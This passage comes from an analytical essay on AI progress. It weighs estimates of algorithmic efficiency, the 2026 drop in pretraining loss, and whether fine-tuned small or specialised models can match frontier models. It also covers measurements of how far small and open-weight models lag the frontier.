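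Estimates based on the abilities of the best models are at the other end of the range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimates from results on 38 benchmarks that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data at 10¹⁹ operations, 2019–2025 | 1.9 |
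| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, extrapolated to growing budgets, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| The 2024 estimate | Published language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared part of progress on MMLU-Pro, 2023–2024 | about 3.5 |
| Ho and colleagues | Many benchmarks combined | about 6 |
| Rumours that Davidson discusses | Gains inside AI companies | 10 |

The lowest figure comes from small training runs with public methods, and the highest from leading companies. One would expect this pattern if the frontier benefits more from algorithms, but it isn't proof, because the higher estimates also include later stages of training, which loss doesn't measure, and cover more recent years. Neil Thompson worked on both the 2024 study and the lower estimate of 2.1. The 2024 study may also have overestimated progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's argument that correcting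 for the link between compute and measured efficiency may cut the study's cumulative 22,000-fold gain by roughly a factor of ten.

Measured efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. In a hypothetical series of sparse Transformers, each model is trained with more compute than the last and is otherwise identical. The models appear to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold. The apparent gain comes from the added compute and not from any new algorithm, so a developer whose budget stayed the same would gain nothing.

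Davidson guesses that companies arrive at their figures by asking how much compute last year's algorithms would have needed to match this year's model. In an example with invented numbers, a company uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that last year's methods could have matched only with 10²⁶, a gain of just over threefold. If the company had kept to last year's budget of 10²⁵, the gain would have been 2.5-fold. Davidson considers this difference small, which seems reasonable for a company whose budget only triples. A developer with a hundred-thousandth of the budget can't assume the difference is small, because it grows with the gap in compute. A company could settle this by publishing how its newest methods perform at several budgets, including very small ones.

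### Cheaper models below the frontier

Mertens and colleagues, who credit compute with most of the frontier's performance, also found that modest performance had come to require far less compute. The least compute any major developer had used to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in roughly two years, from about 10²³·¹ operations to 10²¹·⁴. Scores were corrected so that random guessing counts as zero. With small developers included, the drop was close to 8,000-fold. Shared progress and company know-how contributed about equally to the gain among major developers.

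Different training budgets explain much of the apparent conflict between this result and the finding that algorithms do little for small training runs. A run of 10²¹·⁴ operations is about 250,000 times larger than the 10¹⁶ at which Gundlach and colleagues found 20-fold progress. The two papers also cover different years and measure different things. Careful data selection, fine-tuning and training on a stronger model's outputs can all raise a score on a multiple-choice test while doing much less to reduce average loss on ordinary text. The 50-fold figure also tracks the most efficient model at each date, so it depends partly on luck and on how many developers tried. The average gain that everyone shared was 7.5-fold.

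Matching a fixed score can take less compute over time even if the frontier depends on compute, because the best score keeps rising. In the regression, a developer with a constant compute budget still improves by the shared factor, but the top developer gets that factor and a 5,000-fold increase in compute. The first developer therefore improves on a fixed task while falling further behind the leader.

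Some of the same researchers wrote papers on both sides. *Meek Models* shares all three of its authors with the study of scale-dependent algorithms. Alex Fogelson, that study's second author, led the 2026 sequel to *Meek Models*, and Thompson also co-wrote the secret-sauce study. Their later work weakens the premise in *Meek Models* that all developers share algorithmic progress equally, but leaves its argument from diminishing returns intact.

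The evidence on secret sauce weakens the argument that secrecy will hold small models back. All the large developers got more performance from their compute than small developers did, by an estimated factor of 2.3 in effective compute for DeepSeek and about 60 for Microsoft. These advantages mattered more for building efficient small models than for reaching the frontier. Microsoft's small Phi models were trained partly on text written by larger models, however, and the regression counts such help as the company's own efficiency. Some of the advantage may also reflect training aimed at this kind of test.

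Efficiency varied almost as much within companies. After Mertens and colleagues allowed for compute, date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. On a set of hard mathematics problems the ratio was 186, which they think may be because some developers focused on mathematics. A company's name is therefore a poor guide to how efficient any one of its models will be, and focusing on one subject can improve results there as much as a large increase in compute.

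### The acceleration of 2026

All of this evidence predates November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist released figures that AI companies normally keep private. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's base models, before any reinforcement learning, on a fixed set of the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68.

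The improvement accelerated in early 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the 13 published models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The large drop in loss came between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was scarcely better on this measure than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier.

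Loss fell fastest for one of the biggest spenders, at a time when diminishing returns should have slowed it down. The convergence argument rests on loss, so this is evidence against the view that the frontier had already reached the flat part of the curve. The implications for the coming years depend on the cause, and there are at least two plausible explanations.

OpenAI may have found better ways to train models, perhaps with the help of AI, or it may have been catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. On this account, the model of March 2026 combined two years of ordinary research, and OpenAI followed it with larger runs on computing power it already had. gw treats this as the default explanation. Such a burst would end once OpenAI had used up the backlog, so the yearly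 rate of 0.156 would be a poor guide to 2027.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would help separate the two explanations, since dates don't show how much more compute the later models used. It is also unclear how large an increase in effective compute the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 represents. With the exponent from *Meek Models*, the increase is threefold if the floor is zero and 19-fold if the floor is 0.5, and OpenAI has not published a floor for its code.

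The measurement also has problems. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons between earlier and later models. But it made that change in 2024, so it doesn't explain a bend in the curve in 2026.

Loss also doesn't track ability closely. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. In 2026 the reverse happened, as loss fell faster than its earlier trend while two broad measures of capability, the ECI and the MCI, stayed on theirs. METR's researchers have offered the hypothesis that models differ in how well they use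 additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

OpenAI's record doesn't show whether small models shared in the gain, because the company published neither the sizes of its models nor a separate curve for cheap ones. If the improvement came from better data or methods, OpenAI can use those in its cheap models almost at once, while outside developers have to rediscover them. If it came from larger training runs, a small model can benefit mainly by learning from a larger model.

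### When algorithms matter more than chips

Anthropic responded in December with its own loss curve and an account of where its progress comes from. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Some of the 2026 Claude models that advanced the frontier were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and public estimates of Claude models' compute have typically been too high.

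Kaplan's account is hard to reconcile with the claim that compute explains 80 to 90% of frontier performance. They differ partly because the regression ends in March 2025, and partly because they define algorithmic progress differently. Kaplan is describing how one company's models improved, and he counts everything except raw compute as algorithms. The regression compares models from many companies and attributes to compute any algorithmic gain that grows with scale. If outsiders have overestimated the compute of closed models in general, the regression also attributes to compute some gains that came from better methods. Kaplan's account deserves more weight for Claude, because Anthropic knows its own training runs and outside researchers don't, but it is weaker evidence about companies that have relied on larger runs.

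If Kaplan is right, the frontier's lead would depend on knowledge rather than on outspending everyone else on chips. That lead would last only until the knowledge spread, and a method costs far less to copy than a data centre. Still, 10²⁶ operations would cost $1 billion at the prices in *Meek Models*. Newer chips bring that down, but a training run near that limit is far more than a university or a small firm can afford.

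Finding the algorithms also takes compute. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers have to test their ideas. Gundlach and colleagues note that a method that works well at large scale may help little in a small experiment, or even make the model worse. A laboratory that can run only small experiments could therefore discard the methods that help the leaders most. It might not lose much if it only ever trained small models, but it would never learn how to build a large one.

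Leading companies do guard what they find. In autumn 2026, METR had unusual access to Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the confidential material could help rival developers move faster. OpenAI hesitated even to share its loss figures, which show its progress but not its methods. Pachocki acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture.

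These examples show that companies believe their secrets are valuable, but not how long the secrets last. Secrets can spread when staff change employers, rivals work on the same problems, or developers publish their methods. People who use small models may benefit from a secret method without learning what it is, because Anthropic or OpenAI can put it into its own cheapest model and sell access within months. But a university or start-up that wants to train a model itself has to wait until somebody publishes the method or rediscovers it.

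## The case that specialised small models need not catch up

Advocates of specialisation can accept that the gap in general ability is growing and still argue that it rarely matters for the work businesses pay for. In this section, "small" means having few parameters, except in the legal and financial examples, where the specialised models are large but cheap to run.

### Small models inside agents

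*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, published in June 2025 by Peter Belcak and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia, makes this argument about agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan a task and carry it out with other software. An agent calls its model repeatedly, mostly for small, repetitive jobs such as working out what a user wants, extracting data from a document or writing a command for a tool. Developers usually send all these calls to one large general model. Belcak and colleagues think most should go to models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, for three reasons.

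Proponents argue that small models are already strong enough. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models on tests of common sense and programming while running about 15 times as fast. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools. Newer frontier models have long since overtaken GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, but the simple calls an agent makes haven't become harder.

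They also argue that small models suit the work better. The code around an agent needs each answer in one exact format, and a general model trained on many formats will occasionally use the wrong one. A developer can train a small model on the right format alone. The agent produces the training data as it runs, since every call leaves a record of a request and a response. They suggest logging these calls, removing private information, grouping similar requests, and fine-tuning a small model on each group. Their rule of thumb is 10,000 to 100,000 examples.

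The last reason is that small models take fewer resources to run. Serving a model with 7 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. Most of that saving comes from the difference in size, which is 10- to 25-fold. The saving would be smaller compared with a sparse large model.

The saving from switching to small models depends on how many of an agent's calls they can handle. Belcak and colleagues estimated this share for three open-source agents: 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% for Open Operator, which automates office workflows, and 70% for Cradle, which operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen and clicking. If all calls cost the same, moving 60% of them to a model that is 10 times cheaper cuts the bill to 46% of the original. A model 30 times cheaper cuts it only to 42%, because the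 calls left on the large model already make up most of the bill. Those calls are probably the longest and most expensive, so the real saving would be smaller.

The three percentages are judgements about how the agents work. Nobody tested them by replacing the models and checking whether the agents still finished their tasks. An agent that needs 20 correct answers in a row succeeds 82% of the time if each answer has a 99% chance of being correct, but only 36% if each has a 95% chance. A small model that looks nearly as good on single calls can therefore make a much worse agent.

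One of several objections the paper answers is that a large model will always beat a small model of the same generation, even on a narrow task, because scaling laws predict it and because the large model understands language more broadly. Belcak and colleagues reply that scaling-law studies leave out fine-tuning and assume that small and large models share one design. They add that a small model can reason for longer because each step takes less compute, and that agents break problems into pieces so simple that broad understanding hardly helps. This last reply assumes that something competent divides up the problem, and the paper itself recommends keeping a large model for general reasoning. The reply about fine-tuning matters most, and experiments can test it.

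Another objection is that a central provider can keep its chips busy by serving one model to thousands of customers, while a firm with a dozen specialised models would leave its chips idle for much of the day and need staff to maintain the models. Belcak and colleagues accept that this may be right in some cases, though they expect better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to reduce the disadvantage. They also concede that large models could stay dominant because the industry has already invested heavily in serving them.

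Hardware built for small models could make them cheaper to run. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, propose a chip built around a single small-model design, with different weights loaded for each specialism. They estimate that it would use 690 times less energy per token than an Nvidia B300 serving the same twelve users. This is a company's estimate for its own chip, which nobody has manufactured yet. Their specialised 4-billion-parameter agent also outscores eight open models of similar size on a test of tool use, but that comparison doesn't show whether it could replace a frontier model.

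### A test on relation extraction

*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, 2026) compares fine-tuned small models with large general ones on relation extraction, which turns sentences into database entries. The model receives a sentence with two marked names and must choose a label for how they are related, such as "educatedAt" for a person and a school. The comparison covers seven collections of news, web and encyclopaedia text and two of literary and biographical text.

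The researchers fine-tuned five open models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters on a single gaming card, the RTX 4090. Each run used up to 200,000 labelled examples and took 16 to 22 hours. The original parameters stayed frozen in 4-bit form while training adjusted a small set of added ones. They made 30 versions by tuning each model on general text, literary text or a mixture, with or without two worked examples in every prompt. They also separately trained RoBERTa, an older kind of model that assigns labels and can't write text, on each collection.

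GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the list of allowed labels but no training or worked examples. The scores below are F1 scores (maximum 1), which combine the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of true relations it finds.

| Model | Trained on the task | Examples in the prompt | Average F1 on general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Yes | 2 | 0.844 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Yes | 2 | 0.828 |
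| RoBERTa, 125 million | Yes | 0 | 0.826 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Yes | 0 | 0.821 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Yes | 0 | 0.714 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 0 | 0.693 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 0 | 0.662 |

Without worked examples, the 3-billion-parameter Llama still leads GPT-5.4 by 13 points, but the half-billion-parameter Qwen model's lead shrinks from 13.5 points to 2. Christou and Tsoumakas trained each version only once and treat differences under 3 points as suggestive. The paper's most striking claim, that a half-billion-parameter model beats the frontier, therefore depends mostly on two worked examples that the frontier models never saw.

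Size made little difference among the trained models. With examples in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen scored 0.824, no better than the version a sixth of its size, and RoBERTa came close to both with only 125 million parameters. The models' performance evidently came mostly from the labelled data. Christou and Tsoumakas draw the same conclusion and say their results don't show that small models are intrinsically stronger.

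The frontier models also had several handicaps. GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning switched off, and OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5. Scoring required an exact match, so a sensible answer in the wrong words counted as an error. On literary text, 13% of GPT-5.4's answers weren't valid labels. One of the seven general collections is so regular that a lookup table of entity types alone gets every answer right.

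The literary results show how much the labels matter. On a collection of fiction, the best literary model scored 0.75 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.32. But GPT-4o had written those labels, and only the small model had been trained to reproduce its labelling choices. On biographical text, which doesn't have this problem, the scores were 0.92 and 0.83, so training still helped, but much less.

### Giving the large model the same help

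A fairer test would give the large model better instructions, worked examples or the same training. The hedge fund Bridgewater Associates tried better instructions. It worked with the AI company Thinking Machines on getting a model to decide which documents deserve an investor's attention. GPT, Claude and Gemini models averaged about 50% accuracy across six such tasks, according to The Rundown AI. When Bridgewater's investors wrote the prompts, accuracy rose to the mid-70s. The best frontier model, GPT-5.5, reached 78.2%, and an open model fine-tuned on the investors' judgements reached 84.7%, Hedge Fund Alpha reports.

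Good instructions thus closed about 25 points of the 35-point gap between an untrained general model and the specialist. If the same is true of relation extraction, careful prompts would remove much of the frontier models' deficit there too. The remaining gap is harder to close because experts can write down only part of what they know. The tuned model still made 29.8% fewer errors than GPT-5.5.

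These figures come from the companies' internal evaluation, as The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out. Thinking Machines has an interest in the result because, according to Fortune (2026), it earns its revenue by selling fine-tuning tools to customers that include Bridgewater. The finding that prompts produced most of the improvement is more credible because it doesn't help to sell fine-tuning.

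*A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) also gives the large models fuller instructions. The task is to ask a useful follow-up question when a user's request is unclear. GPT-5.6 Sol and six other untuned models receive the full written rules, the conversation and any relevant documents. This is a better design than giving them only a list of labels, but it still compares models given instructions with a model trained for the task.

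A large general model can still beat a specialised small one when the task requires background knowledge. *Identifying and Addressing User-level Security Concerns in Smart Homes Using "Smaller" LLMs* (2025) tested models on questions about the security of household devices. With no background material in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.40 and a fine-tuned T5, a small model from 2019, scored 0.25. Fine-tuning had raised T5's score from 0.16 but hadn't taught it everything GPT-4o already knew. In another of the paper's tests, the fine-tuned T5 beat an untuned Llama with 70 billion parameters by 0.52 to 0.45.

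Few of these comparisons fine-tune both the small model and the large one. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) does so for models of moderate size. The models classified incidents in the Global Terrorism Database into nine types of attack, with about 170,000 incidents from before 2017 used for training and 38,000 later ones for testing. A fine-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters got 72.4% right, while a fine-tuned ModernBERT, a general model with 149 million parameters, got 75.5%.

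This result supports specialised small models, but only for classification. ModernBERT reads a whole passage at once and produces a label, whereas Llama is designed to write text, so the models differ in more than size. Llama, at 8 billion parameters, is also far smaller than frontier models. None of these studies fine-tuned a frontier model on the same labels, so one might win again if they did.

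The practical case is stronger than the scientific one for somebody with plenty of labelled data and a small budget. Meher spent at most $15 on fine-tuning. The best commercial model tested without fine-tuning, Gemini 3 Flash, got 65.9% right on a sample of 2,000 incidents. Running it on the entire test set would have cost only about $10, so price wasn't a reason to avoid it. The large expense was the labels, which human researchers had spent years producing.

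### General models that absorbed specialisms

Many specialised systems have lost to general ones. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that this is the main pattern in the history of AI. Researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into programs for chess, Go, speech and vision, and made progress for a while, but general methods that could use more computing power then overtook those programs. On this view, the success of specialised language models is also temporary.

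The history of language models partly supports this case. In 2020, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 71.8 on the SuperGLUE language tests after seeing a few examples. T5, with 11 billion parameters but trained on the tasks, scored 90.3, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026). At that point, specialisation outweighed a sixteenfold difference in size. But over the next few years, general models became good enough that most users stopped training a separate model for every task.

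A well-known example is BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters that the data company Bloomberg announced in March 2023. About half of its training text was financial. Later that year, researchers found that GPT-4, which had no special training in finance, beat it on most of the financial tests they compared. BloombergGPT was not small, and it had cost far more than fine-tuning would have. Its results show that training a model on a large amount of text about a subject may not be enough to match a stronger general model.

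In law, too, general models at first overtook a specialised one. Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, had a custom legal model. By mid-2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, Grok 3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 were all beating it on Harvey's own benchmark, and the company abandoned the model, according to Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS*.

Sutton's argument applies less well to fine-tuning, however. His essay is about knowledge that people build into programs by hand, but a fine-tuned model learns from examples. A fine-tuned model also starts from a general model, so it benefits when general models improve. Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT from scratch, and it had to compete with GPT-4, whereas a bank today can fine-tune the latest open model and keep most of that model's general ability.

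The terrorism study separates these two kinds of specialisation. Besides ModernBERT, it includes ConfliBERT, which was initially trained on 33 million tokens of text about armed conflict. Training a model on text from a field before giving it labelled examples of a task is called domain pretraining. After fine-tuning, ConfliBERT got 79.3% right, 3.9 points more than ModernBERT. Domain pretraining therefore helped, but fine-tuning made the larger difference, since both models were well ahead of every model that had not been fine-tuned.

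Meher argues that domain pretraining is losing its value because general models are now trained on so much text. The original BERT, from 2018, was trained on about 3.3 billion tokens. ModernBERT was trained on 2 trillion, which must include plenty of news about wars and terrorism. The argument is plausible, but the study compares models at one time and doesn't measure a trend. The relation-extraction experiment adds some support. Christou and Tsoumakas trained Llama on about 80 million tokens of literature before fine-tuning it, and its average literary score rose by only 0.001, probably because many of those novels were already in its training data.

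### The race on one task

A fine-tuned model's score stays where it is until somebody retrains the model, while the best frontier score keeps rising. The lead therefore has an expected lifetime. Let S be the specialist's accuracy, F the frontier's accuracy today, and g the factor by which the frontier's odds of a right answer grow each year. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The frontier then catches up after

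T = ln{[S / (1 − S)] / [F / (1 − F)]} / ln g

The odds of success at choosing documents for Bridgewater are 5.54 for its specialist model and 3.59 for GPT-5.5. Kaliaperumal estimates that the odds of fixing real software faults on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified grew 5.8-fold a year from October 2024. If frontier models improved that quickly on Bridgewater's task, they would catch up in about three months, but if their odds grew only 1.5-fold a year, they would take 13 months. The 1.5-fold rate is hypothetical, but progress could well be slower on this task, because software faults are public and come with automatic tests, while Bridgewater's judgements are secret.

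Earlier in 2026, Harvey and Fireworks AI trained Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, on its own correct answers to legal tasks. Fireworks AI reports that the tuned model fully completed 15 of 100 tasks for $84, while Claude Opus 4.7 completed 14 for $954. The one-task lead could easily be luck, but luck would not explain the elevenfold difference in cost.

Days before the companies published this result, Anthropic released a new Opus model that retook the lead. *هل تهدد نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأصغر شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى؟* (Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor, 2026), a Financial Times column published in Arabic, uses the episode to argue that specialised models that supposedly matched the frontier have often matched only its previous generation.

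Harvey then tried again with other models. In June, a tuned version of GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, satisfied 91.3% of the grading criteria on Harvey's benchmark, up from 85.3% before tuning. That put it ahead of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to *GLM-5.1 Trained Into Top Legal AI Model, Outperforms GPT-5.5* (Morano, 2026). In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Harvey and Fireworks AI tuned that as well. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* announced the resulting model, which completed almost twice as many unseen tasks as the untuned K3. Harvey ranked it first on contracts and second on the full benchmark, gmagazine reports. About a year earlier, Harvey had abandoned its own model.

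Each new open model gives developers a better starting point for tuning, so specialised models have to be compared with the frontier again. More open models are also becoming available. In July, Thinking Machines released an open model called Inkling, mainly for customers to adapt, and previewed a smaller version, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). A firm that has kept its labelled examples can use them to tune a new model fairly cheaply, so its labels and grading system remain useful after any one specialised model is replaced.

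But the winning models have not been small by parameter count. GLM-5.1 has 754 billion parameters, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, and the Qwen model Bridgewater built on has 235 billion. None would fit on a gaming graphics card, let alone a phone. These examples show that specialisation can make up for the weaknesses of a model that costs less per task, but not that a model with 3 billion parameters could draft a contract or do other long, varied work as well as frontier models.

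Cheap general models are also a threat, because a specialist whose only advantage is its price can lose that advantage without any progress at the frontier. Kaliaperumal notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna came out eleven weeks after GPT-5.5 and beat it on 9 of 23 benchmarks at a fifth of the price per token. After a later price cut, Luna's input tokens cost one twenty-fifth as much as GPT-5.5's did. Bridgewater's specialist was 13.8 times cheaper per task than the best frontier model in its test. For a job that is mostly reading, Luna may now be cheaper than the specialist, though it might not be accurate enough.

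### Which jobs suit a specialist

Small models are best suited to narrow tasks, especially when the set of possible answers is short and fixed. In relation extraction, a model with 125 million parameters came within two points of the best single model. On literary text, more than 99% of the best tuned models' answers were valid labels, which matters when another program has to process the output.

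The same training makes a specialist fragile if the format changes. Two of the 30 tuned versions in the relation-extraction study failed badly. One wrote out reasoning instead of a label and scored zero, and the other used labels from the wrong collection and scored 0.28. Removing the worked examples from the prompt also hurt models that had trained with them, and those under a billion parameters lost 41 points on average. A firm that often changes its categories or instructions would have to keep retraining its specialist model, while a general model could follow the new instructions.

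Private data gives a specialised model its most durable advantage. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* attributes its result to the investors' own labels rather than public financial text. In the terrorism study, every commercial model not trained for the task had an F1 score below 0.10 on the category "Unknown", against 0.65 for ConfliBERT. The database's human coders had decided what counted as "Unknown", and a model could learn that only from their decisions. A larger general model has no obvious way to discover such a convention. AI companies can narrow this advantage by hiring experts to write training data, as Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor point out, but those experts can't supply another firm's private judgements.

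Checkable answers let a firm collect correct attempts for training its specialised model and notice when a newer general model has overtaken it. They also let frontier companies train their own models by reinforcement learning. A specialised model should therefore lose its lead quickly on tasks with a public, automatic check, and keep it longer where only the firm can check the answers.

Models with more prior knowledge do better on rare cases. ModernBERT matched ConfliBERT at recognising kidnappings, which appeared more than 10,000 times in the training data. On hijackings, which had 613 examples, it scored 0.37 against ConfliBERT's 0.70. Even the tuned Llama, which was weaker overall, scored 0.63. Meher plays down this weakness because the three rarest types make up under 2% of incidents. But ModernBERT also identified 483 fewer assassinations than ConfliBERT, and assassinations are 7%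 of the total. A hospital or a bank may care most about rare cases, and an average score is then a poor guide to whether a specialist model is good enough.

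## What measurements of the gap show so far

The best-known measurements compare the best downloadable model with the best closed one. Many downloadable models are very large, so these comparisons don't measure whether small models are keeping up. A few researchers have tracked models that fit on a home computer, and others have data on the cheap models that leading companies sell.

### Models that fit on one gaming card

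In the main comparison of small models, from August 2025, Epoch AI found that they lagged the frontier by 6 to 12 months. For each of four measures, it fitted one straight line to the record scores of open models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card and another to the frontier's record scores, then took the average distance in time between the two lines.

| Measure | What it is | Average lag in months |
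|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 7.3 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several tests | 6.3 |
| LM Arena | Votes by users who compare two models' answers | 12.4 |

In a typical case, EXAONE 4.0 32B, a model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. The three shorter lags are not independent evidence, because the Artificial Analysis index includes the other two tests.

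The lag was longest on LM Arena, where people judge the answers. In August 2025 the best small model there was 79 points behind GPT-5, which means that users would prefer GPT-5's answer about 61% of the time. But small models were improving by 125 points a year and frontier models by 80, and at those rates small models would catch up in less than two years. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than the measured lag.

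Epoch AI has not repeated the comparison. Its research list, *Open-weight models*, includes several studies from 2026, but none covers only models that fit on a gaming graphics card.

Tunguz (2026), in *Mainframes became personal. So will your data center*, summarises research by Jon Saad-Falcon, Avanika Narayan and others on how often the best local model equals or beats a frontier model on everyday requests. The share rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 71.3% in 2025. Ties count in the small model's favour, so the share rises as more requests become easy enough for both models to answer well. Tunguz also gives 89% for 2026, but that is the most a user could achieve by picking the best of many local models for each request, so it isn't comparable with the earlier figures, which are for a single model.

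### Small models on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI makes a rough update possible. The method of Ho and colleagues gives every AI model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting all the known scores at once gives the values of C, D and a, so the index can rank two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

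The rise of 14 points a year comes from a line that Epoch AI fitted to the 13 reasoning models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026. Extended to mid-November 2026, the line reaches 168, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 that month. That is six points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend. It is also at the top of the interval, so this one model isn't enough to show that the frontier has sped up again.

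Epoch AI's data also include some models that fit on a gaming graphics card. The table compares the highest-scoring one from each half-year with the frontier on the day that model came out.

| Small model | Released | ECI | First frontier model to reach that score | Lag in months | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 122.4 | GPT-4 | 15 | 7.6 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 131.0 | o1-mini | 3 | 5.6 |
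| Magistral Small | June 2025 | 134.2 | o1-mini | 9 | 13.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 136.8 | o1 | 8 | 10.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | April 2026 | 145.0 | o3 | 12 | 13.5 |

The score gap roughly doubled between 2024 and the middle of 2025 and has since stayed about the same. The one smaller figure, for gpt-oss-20b, lasted two days, until GPT-5 came out and raised the gap to 13.2. The lag shows no clear trend and averages about nine months, in the middle of Epoch AI's earlier range. This is the pattern to expect if small models stayed roughly the same time behind a frontier that had started to move faster.

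Individual lags are unreliable because the frontier advances in jumps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 130.0 in June 2024, so if Phi-4 had scored about a point lower, its lag would have been six months instead of three. The data also leave out some strong small models. In Epoch AI's 2025 comparison, EXAONE 4.0 and a version of Qwen3 with about 30 billion parameters both beat gpt-oss-20b on the Artificial Analysis index, but neither has an ECI score. So the gap in the summer of 2025 was probably smaller than the table suggests, which would mean that small models have fallen further behind since then than the table shows.

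### Open-weight models of any size

Open-weight models are easier to follow because people test them more, but few of the best ones are small. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even with each parameter rounded to 4 bits, it takes up about 1.5 terabytes of memory, as much as 47 of the largest gaming graphics cards combined. A study of such models shows how soon a capability spreads beyond the control of a few companies, but not how soon it can run on a laptop.

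The two questions are still connected because a small downloadable model is also an open-weight model. The best small model therefore can't be closer to the frontier than the best open model on the same measure. In mid-April 2026, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B was 13.5 ECI points behind the frontier, while GLM-5.1, a far larger open model, was 7.7 points behind. So the best open models shared more than half of the small model's gap, and the other 5.8 points separated large open models from small ones.

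In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had been an average of 3.5 months behind the frontier since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 points. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of four months and a score gap of 8 points. The increase is small compared with the uncertainty, and the method also changed slightly, from averaging over scores to averaging over days.

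Both estimates favour open models. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random samples of its data, and the 2026 study counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the samples. An open model could therefore count as having caught up even if its actual score was lower. When Epoch AI required the actual score to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six. The six-month lag fits the 8-point score gap better, because the frontier rises 14 points a year and so takes almost seven months to rise 8 points.

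Raschka (2026) made a more recent calculation in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using a different index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

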